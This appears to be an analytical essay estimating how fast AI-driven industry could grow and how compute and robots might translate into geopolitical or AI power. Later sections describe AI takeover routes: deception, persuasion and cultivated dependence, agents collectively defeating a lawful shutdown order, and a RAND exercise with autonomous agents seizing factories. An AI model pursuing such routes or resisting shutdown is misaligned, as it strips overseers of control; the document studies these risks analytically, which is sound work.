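Today's factories are designed around human workers, who are expensive and need room to work. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if owners redesigned production for cheap robot labour, using only methods that already exist or that factories used in the past. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means output would double every four to eight months.

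He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With construction delays included, this alone brings the rate to 0.88. Cheaper, less durable equipment would bring another gain. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so there is little point in making machines last that long. But nobody has tested how flimsy most industrial equipment can be before it stops working well.

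Older production methods could also raise the rate. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. If robots do the work, a 1947 steel mill designed for fifty workers may be a better investment than a modern one designed for five, as long as the old mill needs much less machinery. When Binder lets each product be made by the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and adds other improvements, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84. This is the least reliable part of the range because few products are similar enough to compare across seventy years, and some of the comparisons depend on adjusting old prices for inflation.

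### Forethought's robot doubling times

Forethought's initial figure for the time it would take to double the world's stock of robots and similar machines is about a year. The first of its two simple methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing produces value equal to about half of its physical capital each year, so the stock would double in about two years if all of that value became new factories. Forethought expects superhuman AI management to shorten this by a factor of two to four. It also thinks running the factories day and night would more than offset the cost of robot labour.

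The factory method leaves out the power stations and mines that manufacturers rely on, which also have to double. Binder's estimate deserves more weight because it uses input-output tables, which include them. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, whose earlier work contributed to Binder's series, with suggesting the factory method.

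The second method starts from an estimate that a $100,000 robot could earn back its price in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because robots would have to build new factories instead of renting space in existing ones, and hurried construction costs more. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings the estimate back down to about a year or less. In practice, Forethought more cautiously concludes that the first doublings will probably take a few years each. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, while the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

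Later doublings could be much faster because manufacturers tend to get better at making things as they make more of them. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. If robots followed the same pattern, their growth rate would double after every three doublings of the stock. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take a year and a half, and so on. After just under six years, the stock would have doubled 15 times, making it about 33,000 times larger, and would be doubling every 11 days.

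This extrapolation can't hold for long, since it would soon imply infinite growth. Forethought estimates that sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ humanoids, a billion times the number ever made, and that doubling times would fall to days or less before the population got that large. The main weakness of the extrapolation, as Forethought acknowledges, is that it applies only to robots. If factories or power stations improved more slowly, they would limit how fast the whole industry could grow.

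Forethought also argues from biology that doubling in days or weeks is physically possible. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, and rats take about six weeks. Smaller things generally reproduce faster, so Forethought expects machines to shrink, eventually to the scale of atoms. An engineer commenting on the third part of Binder's series made a similar argument for ordinary machine tools and estimated that a machine shop a fifth of the normal size could copy itself in about five weeks.

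Animals show that complicated machines can reproduce quickly, but a fruit fly has a much easier job than a factory because it eats food that other organisms have made. I expect an industry that starts from ore to reproduce much more slowly unless its designers find very different ways to make things.

### Chips

Advanced chips may be the hardest thing for an automated industry to make. Chip factories take a long time to start working well and depend on extremely precise machines from a few suppliers. The main argument against chips limiting growth is that they are a small part of what a growing economy needs, so the economy could spend far more on them and still grow quickly.

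But the cost of a product doesn't show how fast manufacturers can expand production. The 71-sector model groups chips with computers and other electronics, so it might not show a shortage of the machines that print the smallest circuits. Binder considers it plausible that chips and robots would limit growth more than electricity or metals, and says they are harder to analyse from basic physics.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 20 million robots would need about 10 million H100-equivalents running at peak speed. Chips in service typically run at 5–30% of peak, so the robots would need between 34 million and 200 million, or roughly two to ten times the total sold by the end of 2025. A few more years of growth at the 2025 pace could be enough, but every other use of AI would draw on the same supply of chips.

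### Electricity from solar panels

An industry that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels can supply the energy to make more panels. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. Today's large solar installations take about a year. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that present solar technology would limit a fully electric economy to a growth rate of 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 using today's energy sources. The solar limit still allows the economy to double in about 17 months, but it is a serious objection to doubling every few months with current technology.

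It also makes the earlier summary figures look optimistic. They allow for doubled capital needs in mining and fuel production, which lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70. When Binder models a complete replacement of fossil fuels, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, before accounting for construction delays. Four hours of storage wouldn't keep factories running through the night, so the solar figure should probably be lower. In his article for a general audience, Binder accepts that a fully electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one.

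Better panels could remove much of this limit. Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder sketches a thin plastic solar film that would be rolled out across the ground and last one year, with batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. Even with a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Once he counts the energy and time needed to build the factories, it could double in 16 days. Across his designs, doubling times range from about ten days to a month.

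This seems a reasonable estimate of what physics allows, but the design is far from a working product. It uses perovskite solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and a battery catalyst that would have to last a year. Even free energy would raise the growth rate of Binder's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because makers of steel and machine tools would then become the bottleneck.

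### Raw materials

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first and force miners to dig deeper or process poorer ore. Binder tests the effect of this by increasing the capital that mines need. He expects that requirement to rise two- to threefold for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings of the economy, and about 1.5-fold for iron. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

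Oil is a larger problem than metals. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. In the extreme case where all mining, including oil and gas, needed twenty times as much capital, the emergency rate would fall to 0.17, a doubling time of about four years. The switch to electricity therefore matters more to the forecast than any shortage of metals.

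At about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power use, the solar panels in Binder's design would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost, and other solar cells might avoid caesium.

Forethought points out that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people have found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and improved their mines. In an online discussion of its note, a reader replied that limited land kept most human societies close to subsistence for most of history. Forethought added in the discussion that faster growth would also bring more labour and machines to gather resources. That would help with mining, but substitutes have often taken decades to develop, and an economy that doubles every year would need them much sooner. Binder's estimates of specific minerals are therefore more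 convincing than the historical argument.

### Construction time

A half-built factory produces nothing, and the cost of waiting rises with the growth rate. If a is the growth rate with no delay and L is the delay in years, the actual rate g satisfies:

**g = a × e^(−gL)**

A three-month delay reduces an economy's growth rate from 1 a year to 0.82. Making its capital ten times as productive raises the rate to only 3.8, less than five times as much. Delays therefore slow growth modestly when the doubling time is one year, but they would be the main limit on growth if it were one month.

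The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders don't buy all the materials on the first day. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so the average delay there was less than three months. Even if buildings had an average delay of two years, Binder's emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, and the economy would still double in about 17 months. Construction time is a much stronger argument against Forethought's later doublings in days or weeks, which would require builders to finish whole factories that quickly.

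### Unreliable robots and tasks left to people

Binder's and Forethought's calculations cannot show that robots will be able to do all physical work. In recent tests on real robots, the best language model failed more than half of its attempts. Binder replies that only the control is missing. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. An AI that could do every remote job could also control such machines, because remote work includes tasks that need spatial reasoning and fast reactions.

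The argument is plausible for skill, but it applies less well to reliability over months of continuous work. If an unreliable robot did a tenth as much work, it would be like one that cost ten times as much, and Binder's economy could still grow reasonably fast. Robots that stopped production lines would do more harm, because all the other machines would stand idle too. If breakdowns cut factories' operating hours from emergency levels to current ones, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.56.

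People may have to keep doing some tasks for much longer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, argue that such weak links would limit explosive growth. Binder replies that workers who lose their old jobs could move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

That reply works best when the remaining tasks are easy to learn. A former accountant could inspect finished parts after some training, but might need years to learn to repair a chip-making machine, even with help from AI. The two sides disagree more about whether automation will be complete than about arithmetic. Binder acknowledges that if it isn't complete, economists who predict slow growth may be right.

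### Regulation

Governments could limit growth by refusing permits for power stations, mines or robot factories. The third part of Binder's series assumes that regulation takes no time, so its faster growth rates describe what industry could do if governments allowed it. If half of output were saved and approvals raised the average construction delay from six months to a year, the first doubling of utility output would take 5.8 years instead of 4.3.

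Binder thinks governments would find it very hard to stop an industrial explosion completely. If one US state banned the robots, investors could build in another, and a country that refused them would fall behind countries that allowed them. He expects that some government would eventually permit them.

This is a good argument that a ban in one place wouldn't stop the industry everywhere, but a country that allowed it would still need chips and machine tools from abroad. The few governments that control much of that supply could delay their rivals for years by restricting exports. Their influence would be greatest at the beginning, before the new industry could make its own chips and tools.

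## How physical capacity becomes power over other people

Factories and robots give their owner power over other people only to the extent that those people depend on the machines, fear them or obey whoever controls them. The United States has a far larger economy than Russia, but it can't dictate terms to Russia, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. People can also respond to a growing power by trading with someone else, arming themselves, attacking first or refusing orders. A count of chips or robots includes none of these responses, so the last step, from physical capacity to power over people, is the hardest to estimate.

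### Outgrowing the rest of the world

One country might come to dominate the others without attacking any of them, by growing faster for long enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) presents this as a route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination, though Forethought considers its conclusions tentative.

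When two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs never changes. An industrial explosion could break this pattern. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger of two economies grows at a faster percentage rate, and an early lead widens. Forethought illustrates this with a simple equation:

**Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)**

Suppose a country's growth rate at any moment equals k times its current output. If its output starts at Y₀, its output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t). If k is 0.001 and two isolated countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, the larger initially grows by 6% a year and the smaller by 4%. After 15 years, the larger produces 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the smaller produces 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

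| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The last few percentage points require extreme growth. In year 15, the larger country's output is on course to double in ten months, close to Binder's faster estimates for an automated economy that reinvests everything. Its share passes 99% only when output is doubling in about two weeks, a month before the equation gives infinite output. A country could therefore produce most of the world's output at growth rates that seem achievable, but near-total dominance would require much more speculative rates.

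### Trade and the spread of technology

The example assumes that the two countries don't trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

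An American lead in AI might be enough to reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so the bloc could outgrow all other countries.

But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and could soon make up the loss if its economy doubled every year. Assuming equal losses favors the leader, because a country that relied on a single foreign supplier for a vital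 machine might lose much more than its rivals. Forethought thinks the leader would more likely reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries can copy the leader's technologies by studying finished products instead of inventing each one themselves. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technologies. The leader's government could try to keep new inventions at home, but its own companies would want to sell them abroad, and a foreign buyer could take a robot apart to learn how it works.

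Copying helps more when the copiers have better AI of their own. If the leader's technology improves a hundred times faster than normal and foreign engineers still need two years to copy a machine, their copy will be two centuries of ordinary progress behind by the time they finish. Engineers with nearly equal AI would work much faster, and they might need less time than the machine's inventors did because they start with a working example. A few months' lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly, and much less once progress slows and others catch up.

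Physical capacity outside the leading country also gives its owners bargaining power. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn the most by directing production in places such as Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, German factory owners might keep most of the gains. The German government could also tax the new robots, since they would be on German soil.

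Members of a winning bloc might worry that some of their partners will later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a binding commitment could overcome this fear, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. Without that effort, the objection that other countries would copy the technology seems strong enough to defeat the argument. Forethought thinks the effort would most likely come from an alliance that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power in the leading country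 might also attempt it. A country that got far ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming energy and materials in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

A company would find this much harder. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Forethought imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The machines would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. Forethought initially thought such fast growth was unlikely, but now finds it more plausible if AI has already improved itself far beyond human level when the nine months begin. The owner of a million chips, with $4 billion a year to invest, would have to double its first year's investment about 17 times to match the world's capital, even if no one else's capital grew.

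### Rivals may act first

Forethought deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling away. In the worked example, the rival's best chance comes early. In year 10, an attack or embargo that cut the larger country's output by 56% would put it behind, and the equation would then favour its rival. By year 15, the cut would have to exceed 83%. A country that expects another to outgrow it therefore has a reason to act early.

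Whether a lagging country would risk attacking its rival depends partly on how suddenly the rival's advantage arrives. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares two cases. If AI's benefits grow gradually with computing resources, the lagging country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead quickly becomes decisive, the country may prefer the damage of a war now to the harm it expects later. An embargo is less dangerous than an attack, but it works only if the main suppliers take part and accept the lost sales.

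### A short lead in AI as a military advantage

Better weapons could bring domination sooner than economic growth would. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.

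The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military research. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. A six-month lead would equal only about five, much less than the coalition had, so Aschenbrenner needs a different argument for his claim that a few months might also be enough. He suggests that AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in those months, and that the first superintelligence might disable an opponent's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

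Intelligence alone may not be decisive in battle. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that war may offer a brilliant commander fewer chances to win outright than people expect, although an AI's speed could still matter.

Iraq also differed from a modern great power in having no nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, says superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it can undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at its mercy. The Gulf War is reasonable evidence that a technological lead can bring subnuclear dominance, but not that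 it can bring a strategic monopoly. Subnuclear dominance would still give a state a lot of power, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and the leading state could coerce most of the others unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

### The test of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can absorb an attack and still strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives the smallest prize, V, that would make a first strike worthwhile:

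**V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π**

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, victory must be worth at least 1,020 when the chance of success is 50%, 122 when it is 90%, and 20 when it is 99%. An AI that raised the chance from 50% to 90% would make a strike far more tempting, but the attacker would still have to value victory at no less than about an eighth of the damage from nuclear retaliation.

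The paper holds that this logic fails in a race to advanced AI because the winner would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate. It assumes that dominance without arguing for it, though this is the claim that most needs an argument. The loser would still have missiles in silos and submarines on the day the winner built superintelligence.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the obstacles to destroying a rival's nuclear forces in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher at almost the same moment, and a single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads. The attacker couldn't rehearse the strike, so its leaders would have to trust an AI's prediction that it would work. The defender could cheaply increase their doubts,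 for example with decoys or netting over roads.

Missile defence faces similar problems. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. Even a perfect system would not stop a bomb delivered by other means. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon also concludes that advanced AI would produce neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence.

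Economic size gives a country limited influence over a nuclear power as long as deterrence holds. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy argues that disputes between nuclear powers depend more on which side cares more and will accept more risk. Even a hundredfold lead might change little in a dispute that Russia's leaders saw as a matter of survival.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival costs too much, and that AI could change this. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the side building missiles wins, but the defence would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so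 much of the cost is office work.

The direction of the change Pimpale predicts is plausible, but his numbers support a smaller one. A tenfold reduction would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile, and the defender would still need extra interceptors to deal with decoys. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs two- to threefold. The rest of a tenfold reduction would have to come from production and components. Pimpale gives reasons to expect savings there too, for example that some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, but he doesn't show that all the savings together would reach a factor of ten.

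### Weapons take time to build

Even on Pimpale's account, the leader would have to complete several huge projects, including large groups of satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Rivals would see many of these under construction and could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI or seek a treaty. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, because a defender might have no time to respond. But the attacker would also need to build its new equipment quickly, unless it could win through software alone.

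Slow construction can also hurt the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. The navy plans to use these submarines until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed to hide from today's sensors might no longer be safe. A country that can't replace its submarines in time may have to rely on cheaper measures or other weapons.

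Armed forces also have to learn to use what they get. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared an unprepared force to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would take to redirect its country's computing power in an emergency. In February 2026, they judged that AI's output had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models weren't good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them.

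### Fear of losing deterrence

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if such a strike is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If they think a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack first. Pimpale expects such fears to push countries towards larger arsenals and faster launch decisions before anyone has finished the new weapons.

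According to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals because they see gaps in their deterrents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a weaker nuclear state losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to retaliate if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. The leading country's growing physical capacity could therefore make its rivals more dangerous to it, at least for a time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on withstanding such a period rather than on winning the race, by making its AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals'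 AI-enabled forces.

### Influence without machines of one's own

An actor may need few machines of its own if other people will use theirs on its behalf. It can hire workers, but it can also spend money on lobbying, legal action or a share in a company that already has what it wants. How much this achieves depends on how much money the actor starts with and who is competing for the same things.

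Persuasion can achieve some of the same results without payment. An AI might deceive people, promise them wealth or health, or convince them of a moral cause. It could have a wider effect by shaping public debate, supporting particular politicians or influencing which technologies attract investment. For instance, a law that lets robots replace inspectors could add more to an actor's physical capacity than thousands of extra robots. Human politicians and companies already compete for this influence, and many of them would have AI advisers too.

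Coercion works through fear of what an actor might do, so a small capacity to destroy can give an actor more power than a large capacity to build. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons limit what much richer countries can do to it. On a smaller scale, blackmail can give one person power over another. Threats give people a strong reason to resist, which payment and persuasion mostly do not, so an actor that threatens everyone may unite them against it.

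AI may be most likely to gain power over people through their dependence on it, because this requires no hostile act. If an AI can design vaccines, win elections or improve an army's planning, people will want to use it even if they don't fully trust it. Those who refuse may lose to rivals who use it. Over time, switching it off could lead to deaths or leave a country open to attack, so its operators would tolerate behaviour that they would once have stopped. People could lose control in this way without any single AI taking charge, just as chimpanzees have almost no say over the world's future even though no single person rules it.

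None of these routes guarantees success. An AI that outperforms the best individual expert may still be weaker than a large organisation of people with good tools. Projects that need laboratories or factories are hard to keep secret. Early failures would probably lead to recalls, new laws and closer monitoring. These defences work best when AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from one failure before the next.

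### Orders, offices and consent

A ruler who owns all the tanks in a country still needs soldiers to drive them. Soldiers obey because they accept the ruler's right to command, believe the order is lawful or fear punishment, and many governments have fallen when their soldiers stopped obeying. Aschenbrenner warns that robots could remove this check, because a dictator with an obedient robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular uprising.

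Robots could give a ruler power over people most directly by replacing the soldiers and police whose consent the ruler now needs. That would take far more capable robots than today's, because policing a hostile crowd is much harder than picking brackets out of a bin. The ruler would also need people or machines to repair the robots and keep them supplied.

Robots would also make it more important who controls their software and can approve their orders. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) considers a design in which several AI agents, each with limited permissions, manage the computers that run AI. It shows that agents acting within their permissions can together defeat a lawful order to stop an AI system, even when none could do so alone. The authorities might keep their legal powers, and even own the hardware, but have no working way to enforce the order. Approving each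 agent separately is therefore not enough to establish who is in control. Sahoo and Shenk worked through one simplified design by hand, and they say that their analysis doesn't show that such a capture has happened or how real AI agents would behave.

Companies also depend on permission. Forethought notes that a company that built enough factories to rival a state would give its government a strong security reason to step in. The company might delay this through lobbying and lawsuits, or by making the government rely on its services. If the government did act, the outcome would depend on whether managers and engineers followed the company's instructions or the government's.

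### RAND's exercise on AI-controlled machines

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how people with government experience responded when they had to imagine losing control of machines they relied on. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the same two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In total, 50 participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

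In the first stage of the exercise, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker disrupted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second stage, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The exercise is useful for showing what the participants found they couldn't do, but it can't show how likely such a takeover is, because RAND chose the starting point.

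They first had to decide whom to respond to. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. But if an AI had acted on its own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't easily do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure.

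All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines, but participants judged the government's ability to do this as poor. Officials would first have to know which machines were in use and which were vulnerable. They would then need cooperation from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Participants also worried that a shutdown would harm the public. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software, while others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

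In the second stage, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. They wanted backup systems for essential services, a way to study the AI quickly, and a communication channel to China already set up for this kind of emergency. Much of the expertise they needed was in private AI companies. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would use to coordinate.

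Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group reached agreement internally, but both wanted the government to have a plan for telling people what to do.

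## Why estimates of the conversion ratio differ so widely

Estimates of how much physical power compute can buy differ because each one multiplies several uncertain numbers, and because people use the same name for different quantities. At 2026 prices, the income from a million chips could probably pay about 100,000 manual workers for a year. Assumptions that each look reasonable give anything from 700 workers to more than 300 million, though company accounts rule out most of that range.

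No published model appears to give an overall rate for converting compute or money into physical power, so finding where people disagree requires examining each step of the conversion.

### The closest things to an exchange rate

The players' rules for Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI, give no rate for converting chips into hard power, even though players have to trade one kind of strength for another. Teams act as the United States, China, Tencent or Alphabet. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the players' introduction, gives each team separate scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. A team can spend its budget to strengthen the other three, and some technologies add a fixed amount. Automated propaganda, for instance, adds one point of soft power. The game master settles each action with dice.

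Online arguments about how much compute an AI would need to overpower humanity come closer to estimating the conversion ratio. One participant assumed that matching a human brain takes ten graphics chips and ten kilowatts, and that overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of ten billion brains. The AI would then need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts, several times the world's present power use. If very advanced nanotechnology made the hardware a million times more efficient, 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts would be enough. Other participants thought ten billion brains was too high. They argued that human groups cooperate badly, so ten million well-coordinated AI copies might be enough, or even 5,000, since Stalin took over a country with a single brain.

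The chip figures in that argument now look much too high. Epoch AI's median of 15 digital workers per chip, combined with the power used per chip in Anthropic's fleet, implies about 80 watts per worker. Ten billion workers would need roughly 670 million chips and less than one terawatt, although they could do only the tasks that AI could do in 2025. The number of workers is harder to correct because it is a guess about what humanity could do to defend itself, and the guesses differ by a factor of two million.

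Other published rates cover a single link. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. They took an estimate that a human brain performs 3 × 10²² operations a year and divided it by the 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year that a dollar of hardware then provided. In their simplest model, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if:

**cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000**

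Here s is the fraction of output the economy saves. At 20%, the limit is about $15,000, so an ordinary savings rate is just enough. If a brain performed ten times as many operations, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. The model also assumes that an AI worker can do any job, so a $15,000 AI worker can do a plumber's work without a robot body.

The brain is a poor basis for such a calculation. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* used estimates of the brain's computing power that ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. All the world's hardware at the time could have run tens of millions of brains at the lowest estimate, but not even one at the highest. Epoch AI's comparisons of AI with people on real tasks cut this range from more than eleven orders of magnitude to about three. Timing AI on longer jobs,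 such as a month of running a construction company's office, would probably narrow it further.

### A million chips for one year

A worked example needs one more link than the basic chain from chips to physical work, because the owner has to pay its bills out of its earnings before it can spend the rest. The table gives values for an owner of a million H100-equivalents that uses 40% of them, or 3.5 billion chip-hours a year, to serve customers.

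| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human-equivalent work per chip-hour | 0.3 | 5 | 200 |
| Revenue per hour of that work | $0.65 | $1.20 | $6 |
| Cash left from each dollar of revenue | $0.08 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Manual workers per million dollars a year | 12.5 | 25 | 150 |
| **Manual workers for one year** | **700** | **105,000** | **315 million** |

In the middle column, the chips do 17.5 billion hours of work, which earn $21 billion. The owner keeps $4.2 billion of that and uses it to hire 105,000 people at $40,000 each. That is about 0.005% of the people who do physical work today.

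The low and high figures for work per chip are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval. The prices range from what OpenAI earned per hour of digital work in 2025 to the list price of AI work on METR's software tasks. For cash, the low figure is roughly Anthropic's margin in the third quarter of 2026 before its non-cash donation charges, and the high figure is a rough allowance for an owner that has already paid for its chips. For workers, the low figure assumes that tools and materials double the cost of each worker, and the high figure assumes that AI makes workers six times as productive, as Forethought's two gains for a single employer imply.

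The high column can't be right for today's market. It implies that a million chips earn $4.2 trillion a year, about 200 times what Anthropic earns from the same number. If chips do that much work, customers must be paying very little for each hour of it. The first two links therefore can't both be high, and we can estimate their product from revenue without knowing either one precisely. A million chips earn $11 billion a year at the low end of recent rental contracts and up to $25 billion at Anthropic's rate. Those figures give a range of 11,000 to 1.9 million workers.

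This shortcut works only for an owner that sells its AI's work. If the owner has the AI design a weapon or plan a takeover, revenue doesn't show what the work achieves, and the full uncertainty about work per chip returns. That helps explain why people who imagine an AI working for its own ends give much higher ratios than people who start from company accounts.

A one-year span also leaves out most of what self-reproducing industry could add. If the first doubling takes about four years, a stock of machines bought in January would grow by less than a fifth by December.

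### How the uncertainties combine

Suppose each of four links has a plausible range spanning a factor of ten, so the true value could be about three times higher or lower than the middle estimate. The product of the four high values is then 10,000 times the product of the four low values. But four independent estimates will rarely all be wrong in the same direction, so some of the errors will usually cancel.

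The usual way to allow for this is to measure each range in orders of magnitude, square the widths, add them and take the square root. Four independent ranges of one order each give √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 orders, or a factor of 100. If the links are fully correlated, so that an error in one always comes with an equal error in the others, the widths simply add to four orders, or 10,000. For cases in between, with a correlation r between every pair of links:

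**combined width in orders of magnitude = √(4 + 12r)**

A correlation of 0.5 gives 3.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1,500. The formula assumes that each link's uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and that all the ranges cover the same probability.

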